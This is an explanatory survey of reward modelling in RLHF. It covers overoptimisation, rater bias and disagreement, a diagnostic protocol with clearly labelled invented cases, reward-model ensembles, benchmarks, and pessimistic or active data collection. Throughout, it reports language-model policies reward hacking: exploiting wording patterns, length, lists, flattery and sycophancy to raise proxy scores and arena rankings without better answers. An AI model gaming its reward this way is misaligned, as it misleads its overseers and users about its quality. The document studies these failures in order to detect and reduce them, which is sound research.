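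The main reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, a Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several answers from the supervised model as the reference.

The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained wording patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

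The policy's answers also became less varied throughout training. PPO learns by comparing the scores of different answers, so a policy that keeps writing similar answers has less to learn from. The researchers connect this loss of variety to the reward model's insensitivity to detail. Without a correct solution for reference, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to answers whose wording differed a lot, and the policy quickly learned those coarse differences.

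Their remedy combined several kinds of reward. Where possible, they used a program to check the answer, for example by running code in a sandbox, and scores on these tasks rose throughout training. On tasks where the reward model was given a correct solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where it was given a reference answer chosen by another reward model, they rose until about step 2,100.

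They also selected prompts from the new set, keeping the 10% in each domain on which the policy's answers scored lowest, reasoning that these were harder to learn and to exploit. They trained on coding first, then added mathematics, and later the other tasks. Compared with PPO on the original million prompts, the whole procedure raised the overall test score from 37.7 to 38.8 for a model with about 25 billion parameters and from 49.7 to 50.8 for one with about 150 billion. In a human evaluation, the larger model's score rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

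Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. The researchers conclude that high-quality prompts are scarce. However, they selected the lowest-scoring prompts first, so the larger selections also included higher-scoring prompts, which are easier to exploit according to their own analysis. They could have isolated the effect of quantity by comparing the 10% with a random fifth of it. They also didn't vary the number of preference labels, so the result is little help to a team deciding whether to buy more.

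### One reward for raters who disagree

The error described so far comes from a habit that raters share. Pooling raters who want different things causes another kind, even if every label is sincere and careful.

Suppose 60% of raters like detailed answers and choose the longer one 90% of the time, while the other 40% like short answers and choose the longer one 10% of the time. Together they choose the longer answer in 58% of comparisons, so a single reward model learns a length bonus of 0.32. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model that writes long and short answers equally often, the tuned policy writes long answers 96% of the time. That suits the majority, but the other 40% almost always get the kind of answer they usually reject.

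More labels would only confirm the 58%. They wouldn't show that there are two groups, because a population in which everyone chooses the longer answer 58% of the time would produce the same data. The team can tell the two cases apart only if it records who gave each label. A rater who judged two similar pairs would choose the longer answer both times 49% of the time if there were two groups, and 34% of the time if all raters were alike.

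Pooling raters' preferences can also produce a pattern that no set of scores can fit. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and always choose the answer they rank higher. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. It predicts a 50% preference in each comparison when the true share is 67%, however many labels it trains on.

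*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the gap between reward and real quality to the way training turns diverse, context-dependent values into a single number. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its first account of the GPT-4o update, writing that a single default can't suit the preferences of all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### Which errors shrink with scale

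More data does reduce some flaws that look like rater bias, if the new labels contradict them. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on forum votes relied on length at first, but less so as new labels contradicted that pattern. It also got better at detecting deliberately flawed answers, but not at matching subjective preferences.

A larger model can also help. Fein and colleagues report results for two Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 and trained with the same pipeline. The one with 8 billion parameters sided with a mistaken user 24% of the time, compared with 43% for the one with 0.6 billion. Shapira and colleagues, however, cite earlier studies in which larger language models were more sycophantic. The two findings are compatible, because a reward model's ability to recognise correct answers is different from a policy's tendency to give them.

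These improvements show up on tests whose answers don't depend on raters' tastes, such as factual questions, mathematics, or texts with a deliberately inserted error. A test labelled by similar raters can't show whether a shared bias has shrunk, because responses that fit the bias score higher on it.

Improving the quality of preference labels can help when adding more labels does not. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. Adding curated pairs did, as did adding discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The uncurated pairs may have had faults other than shared bias, but the problem was evidently not a shortage of labels.

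*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy because a comparison doesn't record whether the chosen answer was better or merely more agreeable. This is convincing for labels from raters who can't tell the difference or don't care about it, but not for preference data in general. If ordinary raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, and people who have checked the facts choose it 5% of the time, the pooled labels favour the correction once the fact-checkers supply more than about 18% of the labels on such pairs.

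## Finding the cause of a failure

When a tuned model's answers stop improving or get worse, adding preference pairs helps if the cause is estimation error but not if it is systematic error. The proxy reward usually keeps rising in both cases, so a team needs other measurements to identify the cause.

### A diagnostic protocol

The team randomly splits its training prompts into two equal samples. It trains the proxy on one and a second reward model on the other, with the same settings but a different seed. The same raters label both samples. Errors that only the proxy makes should shrink with more data, while errors that both models make are more likely to come from the labels or from cases missing from both samples.

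Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an early version of this test by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They split their preference data in half, tuned a policy against a reward model trained on one half, and scored it with a reward model trained on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

The full protocol has five steps:

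1. Measure the proxy's accuracy on its training pairs and on unseen pairs, both at the end of training and at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
2. Measure its accuracy on prompts from another domain. If labels exist there, train a reward model on them for comparison, as Le and colleagues did.
3. Draw 64 answers to each of 5,000 unlabelled prompts. Use the proxy to pick the best of the first 4 and the best of all 64, and count how often the twin gives the best-of-64 answer the higher score.
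4. On 300 of those prompts, ask the original raters which pick is better, without telling them which is which. Ask an independent source the same question.
5. Repeat all this with half of each sample, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with other values of N, which correspond to other KL levels.

Best-of-4 is 0.6 nats from the starting policy and best-of-64 is 3.2 nats, so steps 3 and 4 test whether the extra optimisation improved the answers. A share above 50% means it did, at least by that judge's standard. The two picks are the same answer for about one prompt in 16, and the team leaves those prompts out. For a policy tuned with PPO or DPO, the team can instead compare answers from an early and a late checkpoint.

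A source is independent if its mistakes have different causes from the raters'. Specialists with time to check the facts would qualify, as would a program that runs the code in an answer, but more people from the same rating pool would not.

If the independent source rejects the best-of-64 answers, the original raters' judgments of the same answers can help identify the cause. If the original raters also reject them, the reward model has failed to apply their standard to new answers. If they approve, the reward model has learned their standard, and the two groups of people disagree.

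| Measurement | Overfitting | Poor coverage | Overoptimisation from estimation error | Systematic label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against unseen pairs | Wide gap; an earlier checkpoint does better on unseen pairs | Gap may be narrow | Some gap remains at the best checkpoint | Narrow gap |
| Same source against another domain | Weak on both | Large drop, more than a harder test explains | Little extra drop | Little extra drop if raters there share the habit |
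| Twin's scores for more optimised answers | Near 50% even at low KL | Unreliable, since both may extrapolate badly | Share falls towards 50% or below as KL rises | Share stays high |
| Original raters on the same answers | Near 50% even at low KL | Share falls | Share falls along with the twin's | Share stays above 50% |
| Independent source on the same answers | Near 50% even at low KL | Share falls | Share falls along with the twin's | Share falls although the raters' does not |
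| Doubling the data | Gap narrows | Mainly same-source accuracy improves | Decline starts at a higher KL | No improvement, or a firmer bias |

These patterns are clearest when one cause dominates. Overfitting and estimation error are especially hard to separate because overfitting is one source of estimation error. The practical difference is that stopping training earlier reduces overfitting without new labels, so the team should pick the best checkpoint first and run the remaining steps on it.

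The protocol trains each reward model on only half the data, so the results slightly overstate the estimation error of a final model trained on all of it.

### Two invented cases

The figures in this example are invented. A housing charity has 2,400 preference pairs on tenants' legal questions, one per prompt. It keeps 400 for testing and trains the proxy and its twin on 1,000 each. It uses housing lawyers as its independent source. A software company has 410,000 pairs from users of its general assistant, who chose between two answers shown side by side. It keeps 10,000 for testing and trains its proxy and twin on 200,000 each. It hires fact-checkers as its independent source.

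| Invented results | Charity, 500 pairs | Charity, 1,000 pairs | Company, 100,000 pairs | Company, 200,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, last checkpoint | 100% | 99% | 76% | 75% |
| Unseen accuracy, last checkpoint | 57% | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| Training accuracy, best checkpoint | 76% | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Unseen accuracy, best checkpoint | 60% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy in another domain, best checkpoint | 59% | 65% | 71% | 71% |
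| Twin scores best-of-64 above best-of-4 | 50% | 57% | 84% | 87% |
| Original raters choose best-of-64 | 46% | 54% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent source chooses best-of-64 | 47% | 55% | 40% | 39% |

The charity's reward model overfitted. With 1,000 pairs, going back to the best checkpoint raises accuracy on unseen pairs from 62% to 66%. Prompt coverage doesn't seem to be the problem, because accuracy is almost as high on questions from homeowners as on questions from tenants.

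The remaining problem is mainly estimation error. In the twin, best-of-64 shows no sign of improving on best-of-4 with 500 pairs, but it does with 1,000. The human judgements alone would be weak evidence, since each share has a standard error of about 3 points. The twin's shares come from about 5,000 prompts and have a standard error of 0.7 points. The raters and lawyers also agree closely, so there is no sign of a shared bias in the labels. More pairs of the same kind should therefore help the charity.

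The company has a different problem. Accuracy is nearly equal on training and unseen data, doubling the data changes little, and the twin and the users favour the more optimised answers. But the fact-checkers choose those answers only 39% of the time, almost four standard errors below 50%. The result differs from the smaller dataset's by one point, which is too little to show that more data made things worse.

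This pattern suggests systematic label error, though it could also mean that fact-checkers have different tastes from users. To find out, the company asks both groups to compare answers from the reference model. The groups choose the same answer in 75% of pairs when the answers are about equally long, but in only 48% when one is much longer. The best-of-64 answers average 310 words and the best-of-4 answers 190. The groups disagree about length, and another 200,000 labels from the same users would not change that.

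### What disagreement between reward models reveals

A simple model shows what the twin can and can't measure. Suppose the proxy's score for an answer is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the answer's true quality, an error that every reward model trained on such data shares, and an error specific to the proxy. Call their variances $V_q$, $V_s$ and $V_e$. If picking answers with the proxy raises the average proxy score by $G$, then the average twin score and the average quality rise by

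$$G\,\frac{V_q+V_s}{V_q+V_s+V_e} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\,\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_s+V_e}$$

With variances of 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for shared errors and 0.2 for the proxy's own errors, a gain of 2 points on the proxy corresponds to a gain of 1.6 on the twin and 1.0 in quality. The 0.4 difference between proxy and twin comes from the proxy's own errors, which more data should reduce. The remaining 0.6 difference between twin and quality comes from the shared errors, which only an outside judge can detect.

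Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) measured disagreement between reward models trained on the same human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

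The 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate on unseen pairs of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when used to pick the best of many summaries. When one reward model picked the best of 64, its average score for the chosen summary was 2.21 higher than for a single random summary. The increase was 1.96 when the same choices were scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by those with a different one. Almost a quarter of the apparent gain therefore depended on the choice of reward model. All 25 were trained on the same preference pairs, so models trained on separate samples would probably have disagreed more.

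This also suggests that the twin should start from a different pretrained model if the team has one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues pretrained both of their reward models on the same data, which may have hidden part of the overoptimisation.

The protocol compares rankings rather than raw scores, which aren't comparable between reward models because pairwise labels identify only differences in reward. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a small penalty during training that kept the sum of the scores for the two responses in each pair close to zero.

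### From diagnosis to ensembles

In 2023, researchers began to use this disagreement during tuning. In an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, and the policy maximises a combination of their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three combinations: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They labelled the data with a gold model and trained five proxies of 44 million parameters each on the same 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in the score layer's starting values and the order of the data.

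With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, using the lowest score among the proxies or penalising their disagreement prevented overoptimisation. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the pairs were deliberately mislabelled. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation on the mislabelled data, because a single proxy that scores a response far too high can raise the average.

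PPO was harder to control. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its gold reward considerably. Ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data, so they remained useful even with more labels.

The proxies' disagreement was also informative. During PPO on the mislabelled data, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. A team can log this variance without collecting new labels.

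Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. They used reward models to choose one of 64 summaries, then compared it with a summary from the supervised model, using a larger reward model as the judge. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

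After reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, varying the pretraining seed rather than the fine-tuning seed improved results with medium-sized reward models but hardly mattered with the largest ones. With medium-sized models, the judge's average score was 1.43 for a single reward model, 1.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 2.04 for the pretraining ensemble. With the largest models, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37.

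Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After tuning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty about examples far from the training data, because every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

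The difference between the two studies makes sense given their labels. Coste and colleagues added random mistakes to gold-model labels, so their ensembles mainly had to average them out, whereas human labels can reflect annotators' habits that every ensemble member learns.

Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need during tuning. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three score layers on one shared network and obtained about the same gold reward as with three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other versions that train small add-ons to a shared model or average the weights of several reward models. These versions are less suitable for diagnosis, because reward models that share most of their network are more likely to share its errors.

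The policy's hidden states may reveal a mistake even when reward models agree on it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In a separate comparison, the policy's hidden states for eight overoptimised answers differed clearly from those for eight normal ones. The sample is very small, and an unusual hidden state doesn't prove that an answer is bad, but it could help a team decide which answers to send to raters.

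### Generalisation or measurement?

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure overoptimisation is. Lambert argues in a lecture that it "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". He points out that overfitting shows up as a gap between two scores for the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at what the proxy rewards, including on validation data, but the proxy no longer tracks what users want.

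This describes the policy well, because the policy has learned to earn proxy reward on new prompts too. It is less convincing as a description of the reward model, which has to generalise from labelled pairs to the answers that tuning produces. The reward model can fail at this even if its raters would have judged those answers correctly. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* had nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs but differed in which of 64 answers they scored highest. At most one of them can have been right on a prompt where each scored a different answer highest. Lambert himself lists overfitting of the reward model as a possible source of overoptimisation, and says that which sources produce the failures people see is still an open question.

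The protocol can settle part of the dispute for a particular model. If the original raters reject the highly optimised answers, the reward model has failed to generalise their standard, as in the invented example of the charity. If the raters approve the answers but a better-informed source does not, the reward model has generalised the standard and the standard itself is at fault, as in the invented example of the company.

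The protocol doesn't settle which standard to judge answers by. Fact-checkers can show that long answers contain more mistakes, but they can't determine how much accuracy a user would give up for a fuller explanation. The protocol also can't fully separate a lack of relevant pairs from a reward model that is too small to represent the raters' preferences. Training a larger reward model on the same pairs would help tell these two causes apart.

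### Ready-made tests

Public benchmarks are cheaper than fresh labels, but each replaces only part of the protocol.

RewardBench 2 can serve as the test on other domains in step 2, but it can detect a bias in a team's own labels only if its pairs happen to contradict that bias. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say in *RewardBench 2* that the evaluation of reward models has improved more than their usefulness in later tasks. A good score is therefore a reason to continue testing rather than to start a long tuning run.

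Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Wang and colleagues used in their forum-vote experiments, includes both Chatbot Arena votes and problems with checkable answers. If a reward model trained on more data gets better at predicting the votes but not at judging answers to the checkable problems, it may be learning what people like rather than what is correct.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors when the style of the answers varies. It includes plain and elaborate versions of both correct and incorrect answers, so it can reveal a bias for or against elaborate answers. This makes it a better match for the company's problem than a single accuracy score.

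*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a test aimed at teams with very little data. It has six splits, three for text and three for images with text, each with 80 training examples and 920 test examples. In the text splits, GPT-4o mini rewrote incorrect answers to make them longer, more structured or more positive in tone. The reward model passes an item if it scores the correct answer above the rewritten incorrect one. With 920 items, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect moderate differences.

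However, its design has a serious gap, because the long answer in the length split is always wrong. A reward model could get every item right by choosing the shorter answer, and the 80 training examples could teach it to do so. It would then look free of length bias but fail on questions that need a long answer, as happened with the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on padded correct solutions. A team can fix this by adding items whose correct answer is longer. Rewriting the correct answers with the same model would also help, since the reward model may otherwise learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style.

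Length-controlled win rates address the same bias in policies. Developers added length corrections to AlpacaEval and WildBench after models began to rise in such rankings by writing longer responses. Lambert describes a case from April 2024 in which researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but the result did not hold up in real use.

If a policy's gain disappears once the score is adjusted for response length, length probably explains much of the gain. But the adjustment does not account for flattery, lists or a confident tone, and it can penalise length that readers need. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, which rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after preference tuning. He thinks its longer answers helped raters.

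### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the tuned policy's quality. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave quite differently under optimisation. With a fixed budget for the test set, adding answers per prompt improved the prediction of policy quality more than adding prompts did. Hou and colleagues found the opposite for training data, where adding prompts helped more than adding answers per prompt.

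More answers per prompt probably help because best-of-N and reinforcement learning search for the highest score among many answers. Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank the correct solution above nine wrong ones only 39% of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that scores on RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with several wrong ones, correlated strongly with the results of tuned policies, while scores on RewardBench correlated weakly.

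Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) test reward models on systematically altered inputs in *reWordBench* and suggest that part of the models' recent progress on standard benchmarks is due to overfitting. When they trained reward models to be more robust to such changes, the resulting outputs improved modestly, beating those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

Accuracy can also miss a property that reinforcement learning depends on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the answers all get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

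$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Best-of-N is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

To test this, they trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using another reward model as the gold standard. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with the policy's own answers rather than UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing the ranking. The table shows four of the six, with scores normalised to the same scale.

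| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half with the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None with the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would have ranked the first reward model last. Yet after one epoch of reinforcement learning, the increase in gold reward correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy on UltraFeedback (−0.51). An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the increase, at 0.94.

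The negative correlation may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They also found that if tuning against an imperfect proxy went on long enough, gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Teams may therefore care more about variance when planning a short run and more about accuracy when planning a long one.

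Razin and colleagues also found that which reward model gave the largest gold gain depended on the starting policy. They tuned several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't predict which one will work best for a given policy.

The protocol's table leaves out a failure in which even the proxy reward barely rises during reinforcement learning. The cause may be low reward variance, meaning that the scores for different answers to the same prompt are too close together. The team can check this by scoring ten answers to each prompt, which requires no labels.

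It also explains why a benchmark shouldn't aim only to find the reward model that causes the least overoptimisation. A reward model whose rewards have almost no variance would cause very little overoptimisation, because the policy would hardly change. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the end goal.

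### Judges with the same bias

Many teams use a language model or a larger reward model as the independent source in step 4. This works only if that model doesn't share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and again with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. The large reward model overestimated the policies. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

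A shared bias can raise a policy's win rate without improving its answers. Suppose a judge chooses the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, and the tuned policy's answer is the longer one in 90% of comparisons. With no gain in quality, the policy would then win 62% of the time (0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35%). With 500 prompts, that is more than five standard errors above 50%.

Human votes are a poor check on a model tuned on similar votes. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had this problem, and so did Llama 4's ranking on Chatbot Arena. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place there, but the ranked model was an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Lambert recounts that the released model placed far down the same ranking.

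To test a judge before relying on it, a team can take about 200 answers, have a person or a program write a second version of each that differs only in length, structure or tone, and record how often the judge chooses each version. Eisenstein and colleagues presented every pair of answers to PaLM 2 in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If the judge has a clear bias towards a feature that has become more common in the policy's answers, people who can check the content should label a sample of the comparisons.

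## Choosing what to change

Once a team knows the cause of a failure, it can rule out most remedies. For estimation error, it can use its existing labels more cautiously or collect more informative ones. For poor coverage, it needs labels on other prompts or answers, and for systematic error, it needs labels that contradict the raters' habit. Before any of these, the team should try changes that need no new data, such as using an earlier checkpoint or raising $\beta$.

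### Scoring an answer by its lower bound

A reward model gives an answer a single number, whether thousands of comparisons support it or only one. Pessimism replaces the estimated reward $\hat r$ with a lower confidence bound:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

Here $u$ measures how uncertain the estimate is and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts against the answer.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao made the theoretical case for this before their work on data smoothing. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), they prove that a policy built on the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit can fail in cases where a pessimistic policy comes close to the best achievable error rate, provided the data meet a coverage condition.

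Their later example with three answers shows how the bound can change the choice. In it, A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and loses its only comparison with C. Each answer's lower bound is the lowest score it receives in any set of scores that fixes B at zero and has a log-likelihood within 2 of the best fit's.

| Answer | True reward | Best fit | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
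| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | infinite | −0.86 |

The choice is C under the best fit and A under the lower bound. C's lower bound is low because an answer 1.86 points worse than A would still beat A 14% of the time, so one win is weak evidence.

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a pessimistic learner's choice can depend on which option is fixed at zero. If that were C instead of B, A's lower bound would be minus infinity and the learner would choose C. The baseline therefore has to be something the data cover well.

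### A supervised term in the DPO loss

Nobody can search through every plausible reward model for a large language model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way around this. They tune the policy against an adversarial reward model, which must fit the comparisons while giving the policy's answers as little advantage as possible over a baseline's. Under certain conditions on the class of reward models, this reduces to adding one term to the DPO loss:

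$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The method is called regularised preference optimisation (RPO). If the baseline $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset, the new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on those answers, weighted by $\eta$.

The supervised term distinguishes between policies that DPO treats as equal. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the probability of Ramaphosa fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and that of Zuma from 0.6 to 0.03. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.12 has the same margin and the same DPO loss of 0.27. With a weight of 0.2 on the supervised term, the total loss is 0.65 for the first policy and 0.38 for the second, so training favours the second, which makes the preferred answer more likely.

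RPO can't detect a wrong label. If the only rater chose Zuma, both terms make Zuma more likely.

Liu and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of any policy the data cover well by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. In the proof, they set both $\eta$ and $\beta$ roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the weight of the supervised term falls as $1/n$. A weight that works for 5,000 pairs may therefore be far too large for 500,000.

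RPO reportedly beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, whether the models were trained on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or on a 7,000-pair collection from Argilla. The two runs used different starting models as well as different data, so we can't tell from them how the benefit changes with dataset size.

### A penalty for unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to best-of-N sampling without retraining the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract the squared error from the reward. This needs prompts and sampled answers but no new preference labels.

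The table shows the percentage of correct answers at best-of-512 with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped, but choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward (last column) did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. A team that tries this method should include selection by typicality alone as a baseline.

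The penalty's weight also needs tuning. In a separate GSM8K comparison, best-of-512 accuracy was 76.0% with a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8. These tests used ready-made reward models, so they don't show how many preference pairs a team needs before the penalty stops helping. The penalty also won't correct a reward model that has learned from raters' habits to overrate a common kind of answer.

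Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can also serve as the uncertainty $u$. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate this uncertainty and suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This is consistent with the gains that preference-model pretraining gives on small datasets.

### Choosing pairs for what they would teach

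Pessimism steers a finished policy away from uncertain answers. During data collection, a team can use the same uncertainty to choose which answers to label next. This is called active collection, and it is online if the policy or reward model changes between batches of labels.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest recent saving. Working at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they collected labels in batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt:

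1. The current policy writes 16 answers.
2. A reward model with 100 separate score layers predicts, for every pair of answers, the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.
3. The pair on which the 100 predictions vary most goes to the rater.

After each batch, they update the reward model and the policy.

Predictions for a pair can average close to 0.5 whether or not they vary. If all 100 score layers give a pair a probability of 0.5, they all predict that the answers are equally good, and the variance is zero. If half give 0.2 and half give 0.8, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.09, and a label would help to show which half is right. For one prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

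This method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The offline baseline took all its pairs from the starting policy, trained one reward model and then tuned the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes both from how the method chooses pairs and from updating the models as labels arrive.

Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to the policy update for each answer. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, but with the constant this did not happen. Without it, an answer with a predicted 80% chance of winning gets an update of +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Adding 0.05, for example, makes these +0.35 and −0.25. This may work for the same reason as RPO's supervised term, since the update now pushes one answer up more than it pushes the other down.

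The abstract also projects that a million labels would match a billion. That projection extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times the size of the largest offline dataset, so it isn't a sound basis for a labelling budget. A gold model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the results.

### Why some active methods do no better than chance

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules. They collected answers from 30 language models to each UltraFeedback prompt, used each rule to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model judge the answers. They then trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise.

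| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO, mean of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32B model's answer over a 0.6B model's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, training on the most uncertain comparisons worked less well than training on random ones. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, probably because they give a clearer signal. But a large gap isn't enough for a reward model. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from the same two models, and its reward model did far worse than one trained on random pairs, perhaps because it learned to tell those two models apart.

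In this study, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a related rule that also seeks large gaps gave better DPO policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, so a team that plans to use PPO or best-of-N would lose most of the saving in labels. The method reduces labelling but not computation, because 30 models must answer every prompt.

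In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent saving from active selection. They ran online DPO on 10,000 examples per task with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their active method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Its win rate was no higher than that of random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

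The source of the answers may explain the difference. Oh and colleagues drew all candidates from one policy, so even the largest gap between them may be small, whereas Melikidze and colleagues chose from 30 models of very different quality. Asghari and colleagues also used a single policy, but they trained a separate reward model and selected by its disagreement. They report that their attempts without a reward model were not competitive.

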